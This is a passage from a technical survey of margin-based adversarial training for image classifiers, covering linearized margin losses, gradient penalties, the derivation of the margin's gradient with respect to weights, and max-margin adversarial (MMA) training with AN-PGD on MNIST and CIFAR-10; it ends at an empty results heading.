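Elsayed and colleagues list targets $\gamma$ of 200 to 1,000 on MNIST and 5,000 to 20,000 on CIFAR-10 in their appendix. These are very large for distances between small images. Whether any image could meet them depends on the norm and the pixel scale, and the paper doesn't state the pixel scale. Its FGSM budget of 0.1 suggests that pixel values span a range of about 1, but 0 to 255 is also common. The largest possible distance between two images is easy to calculate for either scale.

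| Norm and pixel range | MNIST (784 values) | CIFAR-10 (3,072 values) |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| l2, 0 to 1 | 28 | 55 |
| l1, 0 to 1 | 784 | 3,072 |
| l-infinity, 0 to 255 | 255 | 255 |
| l2, 0 to 255 | 7,140 | 14,134 |
| l1, 0 to 255 | 199,920 | 783,360 |
| Targets used | 200 to 1,000 | 5,000 to 20,000 |

With pixels from 0 to 1, every CIFAR-10 target margin is larger than the distance between any two images, in all three norms. On MNIST the same is true in l2 and l-infinity. The practical l2 limit on MNIST is even lower, because a digit has an average l2 norm of about 9.2 and a perturbation of that size is enough to erase it. A blank image can have only one label, so digits of the other nine classes can't have margins much above 9.

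With pixels from 0 to 255, an l2 target of 200 on MNIST corresponds to 0.78 on the unit scale. This is below the median of 1.39 that Rony and colleagues measured on an ordinary network, so the hinge would switch off for many digits. A target of 1,000 corresponds to 3.9, which is above the median for any of their MNIST networks. On CIFAR-10, even the smallest target corresponds to 19.6, while their most robust network had a median of 0.82.

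The loss uses a linearized distance rather than the true margin, and this distance can be arbitrarily large if the gradient is small enough. But the appendix reports that on CIFAR-10 the mean linearized distance at the input was about 100 for the margin network and 70 for the cross-entropy network. These means can be compared with the targets whatever the pixel scale, as long as the norm was the same. Since distances are never negative, a mean of 100 implies that at most 2% of them exceed 5,000 and at most 0.5% exceed 20,000, so the hinge almost never switched off.

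(The same numbers are a clue to the pixel scale, but they point the other way from the FGSM budget. An l2 distance of 70 is impossible between pictures with values from 0 to 1. On the 0 to 255 scale it would be 0.27, which is plausible for a one-step estimate on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network.)

When the hinge is always active, the loss is the linear function $\gamma-s_j$. Its gradient does not depend on $\gamma$, so targets of 5,000 and 20,000 give the same updates. Training then maximizes the average estimated distance and keeps increasing the distances of images that are already far from the boundary. Raising one image's distance from 100 to 200 reduces the total loss as much as raising a hundred images' distances from 0 to 1, although only the hundred were vulnerable to small perturbations.

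The shortcut in the derivative skews this further. Two images that each have a logit difference of 2, but gradient norms of 5 and 0.5, have estimated distances of 0.4 and 4. The update weights each image by the inverse of its gradient norm, so the farther image gets ten times the weight of the nearer one. A support vector machine's solution, by contrast, depends only on the training points nearest the boundary. The added cross-entropy partly compensates, because its gradient is largest for images that the network classifies badly.

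Yan and colleagues analysed a linear penalty on the distance for a linear classifier with two classes of equal size and no cross-entropy. Maximizing the average signed distance makes $w$ point from one class mean to the other, so the boundary is perpendicular to the line between the means, regardless of how the points are spread around them. They demonstrated this with two tall, thin rectangles of points, centred at $(-1,-1)$ and $(1,1)$. A vertical line between the rectangles separates the classes with a margin of about 1, but maximizing the average distance gives a diagonal line that misclassifies roughly a sixth of each class.

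### Putting the nearest images first

Yan and colleagues start from DeepFool's perturbation instead of the one-step estimate. Their method, which extends their earlier *Deep Defense* (2018), runs DeepFool on each training image for up to six iterations to get a perturbation $\Delta_x$. Every step is a formula in the logits and their input gradients, so the length of $\Delta_x$ is differentiable with respect to the weights, second derivatives included. The regularizer is

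$$\frac1n\sum_{k\in T}R\big(-c\,\|\Delta_{x_k}\|\big)+\frac1n\sum_{k\in F}R\big(d\,\|\Delta_{x_k}\|\big),$$

where $T$ holds the correctly classified images, $F$ holds the misclassified ones, and $c$ and $d$ are positive constants. For a misclassified image, DeepFool aims at the true class, and the penalty falls as that class comes closer.

The function $R$ determines how the penalty depends on distance. With $R(t)=t$, the penalty is again linear. With $R(t)=e^t$, a correctly classified image at distance $r$ has a penalty of $e^{-cr}$, whose gradient with respect to $r$ shrinks as $r$ grows. If $c=1$, an image at distance 0.4 gets about 37 times the weight of one at distance 4.

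Yan and colleagues also tried restricting the penalty on correctly classified images to those whose perturbation is the shortest of their class in the batch and among the shortest 20% of the whole batch. For a linear classifier on separable data, with the whole training set as one batch, this rule together with weight decay reproduces the support vector machine. They compared the choices on MNIST using the same fully connected network, which had an error of 1.79% when trained with cross-entropy alone.

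| Penalty function | All images | Nearest images only |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, $R(t)=t$ | 2.26% | 1.28% |
| Inverse, $R(t)=1/(1-t)$ | 1.18% | 0.97% |
| Exponential, $R(t)=e^t$ | 0.94% | 0.90% |

Applying the linear penalty to all images made the network worse than using no penalty, even when the objective included cross-entropy and training used the full derivative. This is the closest available test of an always-active hinge, though it used a different distance estimate and a small network. Either remedy alone gives most of the improvement.

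The exponential penalty on the nearest images roughly doubled the estimated margins. On MNIST, the fully connected network's average margin rose from 0.76 to 1.90. On CIFAR-10, the average rose from 0.10 to 0.22 for a 20-layer residual network, whose error fell from 8.20% to 7.62%, and from 0.11 to 0.18 for a 40-layer DenseNet. But Yan and colleagues measured these margins with DeepFool, and they had trained the networks to lengthen the perturbations DeepFool finds. Training could therefore have increased DeepFool's overshoot as well as the margin. They note that in their earlier work, defending against DeepFool also helped against the Carlini-Wagner attack, so the gain is unlikely to be entirely an artefact.

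### Penalizing the gradient alone

A simpler family of methods leaves the logit difference to cross-entropy, which already enlarges it, and penalizes only the size of the gradients. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, derived such a penalty from a lower bound on the margin. For a correctly classified image and a network with continuous derivatives, no perturbation of length up to

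$$\max_{R>0}\ \min\left\{\min_{j\neq y}\frac{f_y(x)-f_j(x)}{\max_{z\in B(x,R)}\|\nabla f_y(z)-\nabla f_j(z)\|_q},\ R\right\}$$

can change the label, where $B(x,R)$ is the ball of radius $R$ around the image. The fraction is the linearized distance with one alteration: the denominator uses the largest gradient difference anywhere in the ball instead of the one at $x$. Since this says nothing about what happens outside the ball, the bound can't exceed $R$.

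In the earlier example, $\varphi(t)=1-t^2$ at $t=0.1$, the one-step estimate far exceeds the true margin of 0.9. Within a radius $R$ the steepest slope is $2(0.1+R)$, so the fraction is $0.99/(0.2+2R)$. The fraction equals $R$ when $R$ is about 0.66, which is the largest margin this formula can guarantee.

The difficulty is finding the largest gradient in the ball. Hein and Andriushchenko could bound it for kernel methods and for networks with one hidden layer, where the local bounds were up to eight times smaller than global ones. For training they penalized the gradient differences at the training points themselves, averaged over all $n$ images and all pairs of the $K$ classes:

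$$\Omega(f)=\frac{1}{nK^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{l,m=1}^{K}\|\nabla f_l(x_i)-\nabla f_m(x_i)\|_2^2.$$

This penalty is called cross-Lipschitz regularization. It does not preserve the bound's guarantee, because the gradient can be small at $x_i$ while the slope is steep nearby. For instance, changing the function from $1-t^2$ to $1-t^4$ cuts the penalty at $t=0.1$ by a factor of 2,500 without moving the boundary.

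Sokolić and colleagues (2017) penalized the Jacobian, the matrix whose rows are the input gradients of the $K$ logits. According to Yan and colleagues, they connected its spectral norm with the margin and then regularized a simplified version of its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The two are related by

$$\|\nabla f_y-\nabla f_j\|_2\ \le\ \sqrt2\,\|J\|_F,$$

so a small Jacobian norm keeps the denominator of every l2 linearized distance small. The main gains came in accuracy when training data were scarce.

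The Jacobian penalty and the cross-Lipschitz penalty differ only in how they treat changes that all the logits share. If every logit rises by the same amount when the input moves, the ranking of the classes and the boundary stay the same. The Jacobian penalty includes such a change, but it cancels out of the cross-Lipschitz penalty, which uses differences between the logits' gradients. Halving all the logits also leaves the boundary in place, but it reduces both penalties to a quarter. Only the cross-entropy term, which favours large logit differences, keeps the network from reducing its penalty this way.

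In 2018, Ding and colleagues argued that this whole family of methods had not yet achieved strong robustness. They wrote that constraining the gradient at the data points is "often too local", and that enforcing a Lipschitz constant everywhere tends to be so strict that accuracy suffers.

### Sensitivity without input gradients

All these losses differentiate the network with respect to its input. *Adversarial Training without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) measures sensitivity using only forward passes. A ReLU is the average of its input and its input's absolute value, and taking the absolute value acts on any particular vector as a Householder reflection, a mirroring across a plane. The paper expands the network in these reflections, which gives one sensitive direction for each ReLU layer.

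In practice the calculation is short. If a layer's values before the ReLU are $(2,-3)$, they are $(2,0)$ afterwards, and the difference is $(0,3)$. The method sends this difference through all the later layers with their ReLUs left out, and the result is a vector $\phi_\ell$ with one entry per class. The penalty then adds a random multiple of it to the logits and computes the cross-entropy loss $L$ against the label that the network currently predicts, $\hat y$:

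$$\sum_{\ell} L\big(f(x)+s\,\phi_\ell(x),\ \hat y\big),\qquad s\in(-1,1).$$

Suppose the logits are $(5,3)$ and $\phi_\ell=(-2,2)$. With $s=0.5$ the shifted logits are $(4,4)$, a tie, so the loss is high. The network can reduce the penalty by shrinking $\phi_\ell$ or by increasing the first logit's lead over the second, much as it could increase a linearized distance by shrinking the denominator or raising the numerator. However, the formula contains no distance to the boundary, and the choice of directions does not depend on the true label.

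Johnson and Rim used a convolutional MNIST network to test whether the directions matter, of which there are only seven in a 784-dimensional input space. At one budget, AutoAttack perturbations fooled the ordinary network on 28.0% of test images. Removing the perturbations' components along the seven directions cut this to 9.2%, while removing those along seven random directions left it at about 25.4%.

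They then trained a network with the penalty and used AutoAttack to compare it with networks adversarially trained with 3 or 40 PGD steps. The attack budget was the l2 length of the perturbation divided by that of the image. At a budget of 0.02, robust accuracy was 98.97% with the penalty, 98.96% with 3 steps and 99.02% with 40. The ordinary network also reached 98.63%, so these similar scores are weak evidence that the methods are equally effective. At a budget of 0.15, an absolute length of about 1.4, the scores differed much more: 17.5% for the ordinary network, 60.3% with the penalty, 72.5% with 3 steps and 76.0% with 40. None of the networks had trained against l-infinity attacks. Under those attacks at 0.15, the penalty reached 12.6% and 40-step training 47.8%.

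The penalty takes 12.7 seconds per epoch, about as long as training with 2.8 PGD steps, while 40 steps take 110.5 seconds. Three-step adversarial training therefore takes about the same time and does better at every larger perturbation budget. Johnson and Rim attribute the shortfall to the expansion, which is local because its directions depend on the units active at the clean image, and a longer perturbation changes which units are active. They claim no certificate and report results only for MNIST. Still, the gain over ordinary training at 0.15 persisted under AutoAttack, and adversarial examples made for other networks were less effective than direct attacks, which is some evidence against gradient masking.

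## How the margin changes when the weights change

The linearized distance is an explicit formula, so differentiating it with respect to the weights is routine, though it takes a lot of computation. The margin has no such formula and is the result of a minimization whose constraint depends on the weights, because they determine where the boundary lies.

Danskin's theorem supplies the gradient for adversarial training, where the attacker searches a ball of radius $\epsilon$ that stays the same when the weights change. The theorem doesn't cover the margin, because the search for the nearest boundary point runs over the decision boundary, which moves with every update. Ding and colleagues derived an expression for the margin's gradient in 2018, and Xu and colleagues later derived a simpler one that also covers the $\ell_\infty$ norm.

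### Differentiating the boundary condition

Write $\phi(x,\theta)$ for the logit margin at input $x$ with weights $\theta$, and $\hat x$ for the boundary point nearest to $x$. Since $\hat x$ is on the boundary, $\phi(\hat x,\theta)=0$. A small weight change $d\theta$ moves the nearest point by some $d\hat x$, and the new point has to lie on the new boundary, so

$$\nabla_x\phi(\hat x,\theta)\cdot d\hat x+\nabla_\theta\phi(\hat x,\theta)\cdot d\theta=0.$$

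In l2, the shortest path from $x$ meets the boundary at a right angle, so it runs in the direction of $-\nabla_x\phi$. Sideways movement of $\hat x$ doesn't change its distance from $x$ to first order. The change in the margin $d(x)$ is therefore $-\nabla_x\phi\cdot d\hat x/\|\nabla_x\phi\|_2$, and substituting the equation above gives

$$\nabla_\theta\, d(x)=\frac{\nabla_\theta\,\phi(\hat x,\theta)}{\|\nabla_x\phi(\hat x,\theta)\|_q}.$$

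The same argument holds for other norms, with the dual norm in the denominator. If a weight change raises the logit margin at $\hat x$ by 0.1, and the logit margin there falls by 5 per unit of distance, the boundary moves 0.02 farther away.

We can check the formula on a linear classifier in one dimension. Let $\phi(x)=wx+b$ with $w=2$ and $b=-2$, and put the input at $x=3$. The boundary is at $\hat x=1$, so the margin is 2. The derivatives of $\phi$ with respect to $w$ and $b$ at the boundary point are $(\hat x,1)=(1,1)$, and the input gradient has size 2, so the formula gives $(0.5,0.5)$ for the derivatives of the margin. Differentiating the margin, $3+b/w$, directly gives the same values, $-b/w^2=0.5$ and $1/w=0.5$. Raising $b$ to $-1.8$ moves the boundary to 0.9 and increases the margin to 2.1, as predicted.

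Evaluating the same expression at the input instead of the boundary point gives $(1.5,0.5)$, which is three times too large for $w$. Elsayed and colleagues obtain this update by holding the gradient norm constant. Their shortcut would be exact at the boundary, because the term they drop is proportional to the logit difference, which is zero there. The margin's gradient therefore needs no mixed second derivatives. It also has no component in the direction that scales up the last layer, since scaling leaves a logit difference of zero unchanged. Most of the computation goes into finding $\hat x$.

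Training needs an accurate gradient of the distance as well as an accurate distance, and one recent comparison hints that this matters in practice. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) put FAB's distance estimate into the loss of Elsayed and colleagues. Robustness fell, and the best resulting network classified only 5.40% of images correctly under a PGD variant at 8/255. DyART, the training method that Xu and colleagues built on the formula above, behaved differently, and the paper suggests that its more accurate margin gradients may be the reason. This explanation remains a conjecture because the two methods also weight the examples differently.

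### A missing minus sign

The formula that Ding and colleagues print for this gradient appears to have lost a minus sign. They work with the loss $L=-\phi$ and write the margin's gradient as $C\,\partial L/\partial\theta$ at the shortest successful perturbation $\delta^*$, with

$$C=\frac{\big\langle \partial\|\delta^*\|/\partial\delta,\ \partial L/\partial\delta\big\rangle}{\|\partial L/\partial\delta\|_2^2}.$$

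Moving outward through the boundary increases both the length of the perturbation and the loss, so $C$ is positive. The printed formula therefore implies that raising the margin requires raising the loss. In the linear example, the formula gives $(-0.5,-0.5)$, but the correct answer is $(0.5,0.5)$.

The formula in the paper has a sign error, introduced at the end of the proof. The first-order condition makes the Lagrange multiplier negative, but the final line gives it as positive. With the sign corrected, the formula agrees with that of Xu and colleagues. The remark after the formula is correct that finding $\delta^*$ and performing gradient descent on the loss increases the margin. The training algorithm follows this remark, so the error doesn't affect it.

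### Where the formula holds

Ding and colleagues prove their formula assuming that the nearest boundary point is unique, that the norm and the loss have continuous second derivatives near that point, and that a certain matrix of derivatives has full rank. These conditions ensure that the nearest point moves smoothly with the weights.

The uniqueness of the nearest boundary point matters because the margin is the smallest distance from the input to any boundary point. Suppose an input at $0$ has boundary points at $-1$ and $1$. Moving the point at $1$ to $1.1$ leaves the margin at $1$, but the formula applied to that point predicts an increase of $0.1$. Such ties are rare, but training can bring an input close to a tie, and a slightly larger step then makes the other point the nearest.

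A boundary point can also vanish. Let the logit margin near $t=1$ be $(t-1)^2-c$, where $c$ is a small positive number that depends on the weights. An input at 0 then has margin $1-\sqrt c$. The derivative of this margin with respect to $c$ is $-5$ at $c=0.01$, where the margin is 0.9, and $-50$ at $c=0.0001$. Once $c$ drops below zero, this piece of boundary is gone and the margin jumps to the distance to the nearest remaining piece. Xu and colleagues point out that the boundary's speed typically goes to infinity in such cases, which they leave to future work.

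ReLU networks break the smoothness assumption because their boundaries have corners. If a corner of a rival class's region points towards the input, it can be the nearest point for a whole range of inputs, so this case can't be ignored. Ding and colleagues prove a weaker result for ReLU networks. The logits are piecewise polynomials in the weights, with finitely many pieces, so a rate of change exists in every direction of weight space. Unless the weights are already at a local minimum of the loss, moving them in some direction lowers the worst loss within the current margin. That loss starts at zero, by the definition of the margin. Once it is negative, no perturbation as short as the old margin causes a misclassification, so the margin has grown. They don't prove that backpropagation finds such a direction.

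The l-infinity norm needs a separate argument because it has no derivative where several pixel changes tie for the largest, and at a nearest boundary point many usually do. Xu and colleagues therefore consider the pixels one by one. Only the tied pixels matter, because the logit margin at a nearest point is insensitive to the others. The tied pixels must stay tied as the boundary shifts, so each changes at the same rate as the margin. Substituting that rate into the boundary equation leaves the l1 norm in the denominator, as the general formula requires. For a linear classifier with weights $(3,4)$, for example, raising $b$ by 0.7 adds 0.14 to an l2 margin and 0.1 to an l-infinity margin. The proof still assumes that the logit margin is differentiable at $\hat x$ and that $\hat x$ moves smoothly, so it doesn't cover the corners of a ReLU network.

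The derivation still works at a point that is only locally nearest, but it then gives the gradient of the distance to that part of the boundary. In the earlier example with boundary points at $-1$ and $3$, the linear step from an input at 0 lands on the far point, at 3. A weight change that moves both points right by 0.1 increases the distance to the far point from 3 to 3.1 but reduces the margin from 1 to 0.9. Xu and colleagues argue that the local gradient is still informative, especially when the point found is close to the input.

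### What a fixed budget does to the margin

Standard adversarial training lowers the loss at a distance $\epsilon$ from the image, regardless of where the boundary is. Ding and colleagues analyzed how this affects the margin. The effect can be shown on a graph for one correctly classified image, with the perturbation length on the horizontal axis and the highest loss an attacker can reach within that length on the vertical axis. The loss is again the negative of the logit margin. The curve starts below zero, never decreases, and reaches zero where the perturbation length equals the margin. A successful update lowers the curve at $\epsilon$.

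If $\epsilon$ equals the margin, the curve drops below zero at the point where it used to cross. The crossing must move right, so the margin increases.

When $\epsilon$ is smaller than the margin, the update lowers a part of the curve that is already negative. Suppose the margin is 1, $\epsilon$ is 0.5, and the loss at that length is $-0.5$. After the update, the attacker needs a perturbation longer than 0.5 to reach a loss of $-0.5$, and an even longer one to reach zero. The length needed to reach $-0.5$ is therefore a lower bound on the margin, and the update has raised this bound. The margin itself may have fallen, for instance to about 0.73 if the curve is now $3r-2.2$ at length $r$, but it is still above 0.5.

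This protection disappears when the budget is larger than the margin. For example, if the curve is $r-1$, the margin is 1, and training with a budget of 2 gives a loss of 1. One update might change the curve to $r-1.5$ and another to $(r-0.5)/3$. Both cut the loss at 2 to 0.5, so adversarial training does not favor either, but the first raises the margin to 1.5 and the second halves it to 0.5. Only the length at which the loss reaches 1 is certain to increase, and that length is an upper bound on the margin.

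The theorem assumes that the update lowers the worst loss for the given image. Real training steps don't guarantee this, because they average over a batch and use PGD to search for the worst perturbation. The theorem also concerns the logit margin, while Mądry and colleagues train with cross-entropy. For a single image, cross-entropy rises and falls with a smoothed version of the logit margin, which reaches zero at a softer boundary where the true class has a probability of one half. A class with more than half the probability is always the predicted one, so this softer boundary is no farther from the image than the real decision boundary. The lower-bound result therefore also holds for cross-entropy, for budgets up to the distance to the softer boundary.

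### Growing the budget during training

Margins are close to zero when training begins, so a large perturbation budget exceeds nearly all of them. Ding and colleagues concluded that starting with a small budget and increasing it as the margins grow should help. They tested this by raising the l-infinity budget linearly from 0 to its final value over the first 50 epochs, and compared the result with ordinary PGD training at a fixed budget. The CIFAR-10 networks were 28-layer wide residual networks. They attacked each one with PGD perturbations made for that network and with those made for the other networks in the study.

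| Final training budget | Fixed: clean accuracy | Fixed: attacked at 8/255 | Fixed: attacked at training budget | Growing: clean accuracy | Growing: attacked at 8/255 | Growing: attacked at training budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 85.14% | 46.47% | 46.47% | 85.63% | 46.19% | 46.19% |
| 16/255 | 68.86% | 46.09% | 22.73% | 70.68% | 47.00% | 21.72% |
| 20/255 | 61.06% | 43.13% | 15.66% | 65.81% | 44.39% | 13.80% |
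| 24/255 | 10.90% | 10.34% | 9.69% | 58.36% | 41.13% | 9.66% |
| 32/255 | 10.00% | 10.00% | 10.00% | 38.80% | 24.96% | 6.88% |

Training with a fixed budget of 24/255 ends at about 10% accuracy, the score a network gets on ten equally common classes by always giving the same answer. Training with a growing budget reaches 58.36% on clean images and 41.13% under attack at 8/255. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.45, fixed-budget training ends at 11.35%, the share of 1s among the test digits, while a growing budget gives 98.89% on clean images and 87.28% under attack at 0.4.

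Ding and colleagues take this to confirm their analysis, but the analysis doesn't predict where the collapse occurs. Raising only an upper bound can fail, but it doesn't have to. For example, a budget of 8/255 also exceeds almost every margin at the start of training, and it works well. Even at 20/255, the network still learns.

Under attack at 24/255, the network trained with a growing budget gets 9.66% right, no better than the collapsed one, and at 32/255 it does worse than always predicting the same class. On CIFAR-10, the growing budget produces a much more useful classifier without improving test accuracy at the budget it was trained for. The collapsed networks may be a reasonable solution to an objective that is too hard to meet. That can't explain the MNIST results, where much better solutions clearly exist but fixed-budget training doesn't find them.

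*On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) explains the collapse without referring to margins. It proves that adversarial training of a linear model produces a constant classifier when the budget is large enough. For example, if one class is at $-1$, the other is at $1$ and the budget is 1.5, an attacker can move any point across the boundary. Any nonzero weight then increases the worst-case loss, so the best weight is zero. For deep networks, the paper finds that large budgets make it harder for training to leave a poor starting region. Its remedy is also to vary the budget, in cycles with a warm-up.

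Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, found that changing the architecture, the optimizer or the attack settings made little difference to the failure of adversarial training at large budgets, but starting from the weights of a network already trained at a smaller budget helped. After five more epochs at 16/255, a CIFAR-10 network trained at 8/255 reached 75% clean accuracy and 32% accuracy under PGD at 16/255. Starting from ordinarily trained weights didn't help, which fits the margin explanation, since those networks have tiny margins.

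But Shaeiri and colleagues also went straight from 8/255 to 32/255. A network trained at 8/255 classifies only about 1% of test images correctly under attack at 32/255, so nearly every margin was below the new budget and the theorem gave no guarantee. Training at 32/255 still raised this accuracy to 16%, although clean accuracy fell to 33%. They attribute the improvement to the adversarial loss being close to convex along the path from robust starting weights to the final ones, and far from convex along the path from random weights. This explains the improvement better than the margin theorem does, though the evidence comes from plots of the loss along single lines through weight space.

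## Max-margin adversarial training

Ding and colleagues proposed max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, which uses each training image's own margin as its budget. They chose this budget because lowering an image's adversarial loss is guaranteed to enlarge its margin only when the budget equals the margin. The margins are unknown and change as the network learns, so the algorithm re-estimates them throughout training.

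### The objective

Let $S^+$ be the training images that the network classifies correctly and $S^-$ the ones it gets wrong. Ding and colleagues start from the objective

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{i\in S^+}\max\big(0,\ d_{\max}-d(x_i,y_i)\big)+\beta\sum_{j\in S^-}L(x_j,y_j),$$

where $d$ is the margin, $L$ is an ordinary classification loss and $\beta$ balances the two sums. The threshold $d_{\max}$ is the margin beyond which an image no longer contributes.

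This is the same kind of hinge that Elsayed and colleagues used, but with the margin itself in place of the linearized distance. The thresholds are also far more realistic. On CIFAR-10 they range from 12/255 to 32/255 in l-infinity, and an image can have a margin that large.

The margin's gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of the logit margin at the nearest boundary point, so training can increase the margin by lowering a loss at that point. If $\delta_i^*$ is the shortest successful perturbation of image $i$, the loss becomes

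$$L_{\text{MMA}}=\sum_{\substack{i\in S^+\\ d(x_i,y_i)<d_{\max}}}L(x_i+\delta_i^*,\,y_i)+\sum_{j\in S^-}L(x_j,y_j),$$

with cross-entropy as $L$ in both sums. It looks like the loss of standard adversarial training, except that each perturbation ends at the boundary instead of at a fixed length.

### Searching for the boundary with AN-PGD

Ding and colleagues use a search they call adaptive norm PGD (AN-PGD) to find $\delta^*$. The algorithm stores a length for every training image. It runs ten steps of PGD with that length as the budget and records the direction of the resulting perturbation. If the network misclassifies the perturbed image, the boundary lies between it and the original. If the network still classifies it correctly, the search continues outward in the same direction, up to a ceiling of $1.05\,d_{\max}$.

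Ten steps of bisection then locate the boundary along that line. Each step tries the midpoint of the remaining interval and keeps the half where the loss crosses zero, so the ten steps shrink the interval by a factor of about a thousand. Bisection needs no gradients, only forward passes. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, the search with bisection takes about a third longer than PGD alone.

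The stored length matters because PGD looks for the highest loss within its budget, and the direction with the highest loss isn't always the one in which the boundary is nearest. Suppose the loss (the negative of the logit margin) in direction A reaches zero at a length of 0.02 and levels off at 0.5 from 0.03 onwards. In direction B, it reaches zero at 0.03 and climbs to 3 by 0.05. With a budget of 0.05, PGD follows B, and bisection returns 0.03. If the network has barely changed by the next epoch, PGD starts with a budget of 0.03, where A has the higher loss, and bisection returns 0.02.

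When the budget equals the margin, the highest loss available is zero, and only a shortest successful perturbation reaches it, so PGD and the search for the nearest boundary point have the same solution. The perturbation length from the previous epoch is usually a reasonable guess at the current margin, so the starting budget tends to be near the value at which PGD is best at finding that point.

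The result is still only an upper bound on the margin, because PGD may miss the best direction and bisection searches only along the direction PGD found. Ding and colleagues treat AN-PGD as replaceable and suggest DDN, the attack that adjusts direction and length separately, as an alternative.

### One image through two epochs

For a CIFAR-10 image with pixel values from 0 to 1 and $d_{\max}=32/255$ (about 0.125), the search ceiling is about 0.132 and the stored length starts at 0.05.

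Suppose the network classifies the frog correctly in the first epoch, so the algorithm runs AN-PGD on it. (Misclassified images skip the search and enter the loss unperturbed.) PGD with a budget of 0.05 changes the prediction to "cat". Bisection then tries 0.025 ("frog"), 0.0375 ("cat"), and 0.03125 ("frog"), and settles at 0.033. This is below $d_{\max}$, so the frog perturbed by 0.033 joins the training batch with its correct label. The algorithm stores 0.033 as the new length, and the weight update raises the probability of "frog" at the perturbed image, which tends to push the boundary outward.

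By the time the frog comes up again, the network has been updated many more times, mostly on other images. PGD with a budget of 0.033 no longer changes the predicted label, so bisection searches between 0.033 and 0.132. The network predicts "cat" at 0.083, 0.058 and 0.045 but "frog" at 0.039, and the search ends at 0.042. The network trains on the frog at this new boundary point, and 0.042 becomes the stored length. The estimated margin has grown from 8.4/255 to 10.7/255.

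If the estimate exceeds 0.125, the frog image drops out of the boundary term. The algorithm still measures its margin in every epoch, so the image returns if the estimate falls back below the threshold. An image that keeps its label up to the ceiling gets a length of about 0.132, just over the threshold, so it drops out too.

At the start of training, MMA training is nearly the same as ordinary training because the network misclassifies most images. Once the network classifies an image correctly, the image enters the boundary term, at first with a very small margin, and its perturbation lengthens as the margin grows. Ding and colleagues' other remedy for large budgets, raising one shared budget over the first 50 epochs, makes a similar adjustment for the whole dataset at once.

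### Why cross-entropy can stand in for the logit margin

The boundary is where the logit margin is zero, so the obvious loss to use there is the negative of the logit margin. Ding and colleagues found its gradients unstable. The logit margin depends on only one rival class, the one with the highest logit. When two rivals are nearly tied, a tiny change in the weights can swap them, and the gradient jumps. They therefore replaced the maximum over rivals with a smooth approximation, which gives the soft logit margin

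$$\phi_{\text{soft}}(x)=f_y(x)-\log\sum_{j\neq y}e^{f_j(x)}.$$

The sum has $K-1$ terms, so it is at least as large as its biggest term and at most $K-1$ times as large. Taking logarithms gives a bound on the error, with $\phi$ as the ordinary logit margin:

$$\phi(x)-\log(K-1)\ \le\ \phi_{\text{soft}}(x)\ \le\ \phi(x).$$

With ten classes, the gap is at most $\log 9$, about 2.2, reached when all nine rival classes have the same logit. The gap is close to zero when one rival class has a much larger logit than the others.

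For example, suppose the true class has logit 3 and the other two classes each have logit 2.5. The logit margin is 0.5, so the network classifies the input correctly, but the soft logit margin is $-0.19$. A search for the point where the soft margin reaches zero would have stopped before reaching this input. The distance to this soft boundary is therefore a lower bound on the margin. However, AN-PGD finds the soft boundary only approximately and may overestimate the distance to it, so the distance it returns is not a certificate.

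Cross-entropy is a simple function of the soft logit margin. If $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the true class, then

$$L=\log\big(1+e^{-\phi_{\text{soft}}}\big),\qquad \nabla_\theta L=-(1-p_y)\,\nabla_\theta\,\phi_{\text{soft}}.$$

Lowering the cross-entropy therefore moves the weights in the same direction as raising the soft logit margin, so the algorithm can use cross-entropy for both boundary points and misclassified images.

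On the soft boundary $p_y$ is exactly one half, so the factor $1-p_y$ is the same for every image. The loss there is $\log 2$, about 0.69, whether the margin is 1/255 or 30/255. An update lowers the loss at the old boundary point, but the next search finds a new boundary point, where the loss is 0.69 again. Except for images that pass $d_{\max}$, the boundary term doesn't fall as the margins grow, so it isn't useful for monitoring progress.

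MMA training leaves out one part of the margin's gradient, the division by the size of the input gradient at the boundary. An exact gradient of the average margin would give an image whose input gradient at the boundary has size 0.5 ten times the weight of an image where it has size 5, but MMA training gives them equal weight. *Does simple trump complex?* describes this as an approximation that Xu and colleagues later improved on. The omission may not be a disadvantage, though, because images with small margins often have large input gradients at the boundary, and an exact gradient would give those images less weight.

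### The added loss on clean images

Ding and colleagues found that networks trained on $L_{\text{MMA}}$ alone had such flat loss surfaces around the images that PGD searched badly. This can happen because, for an image the network classifies correctly, the boundary term involves only the boundary point, where the true class has a probability of about 50%. The term therefore doesn't favour 99% confidence at the original image over 55%. If the loss hardly rises between the image and the boundary, PGD has little gradient to follow, and training then uses boundary points that aren't the nearest ones.

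Their solution was to add cross-entropy on the unperturbed images, for the whole batch $B$:

$$L_{\text{total}}=\tfrac13\sum_{i\in B}L(x_i,y_i)+\tfrac23\,L_{\text{MMA}}.$$

The added term lowers the loss at the images, which makes the loss surface steeper between each image and the decision boundary. An image's two weights then depend on how the network currently handles it.

| Image | Weight on the original image | Weight on its boundary point |
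|---|---|---|
| Misclassified | 1 | 0 |
| Correct, margin below $d_{\max}$ | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Correct, margin at or above $d_{\max}$ | 1/3 | 0 |

Ding and colleagues measured the benefit of the clean loss by attacking CIFAR-10 networks trained with and without it, using $d_{\max}=32/255$. They ran PGD on the network itself (a white-box attack) and also applied perturbations made for other networks (transfer attacks). Without the clean loss, the network classified 53.70% of images correctly under white-box PGD at 8/255, but only 46.31% under white-box and transfer attacks combined, so white-box PGD had missed adversarial examples for 7.39% of the test images. With the clean loss, this gap fell to 3.02 percentage points, and accuracy under the combined attacks rose slightly to 47.18%.

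Oddly, the extra loss on clean images lowered clean accuracy, from 86.11% to 84.36%. Ding and colleagues explain that a steeper surface helps PGD find stronger perturbations during training, so the network becomes more robust but less accurate. Accuracy averaged over clean images and all the tested budgets rose from 28.36% to 29.39%, which fits this explanation.

They think gradient masking probably doesn't explain these networks' robustness, since the networks also resisted an attack that uses no gradients and the gap was almost zero on MNIST. But a gap of 3 points means that PGD, following the network's gradients, missed some adversarial examples. The combined attacks are therefore a better test than white-box PGD, and AutoAttack later lowered the score further.

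### Results on CIFAR-10

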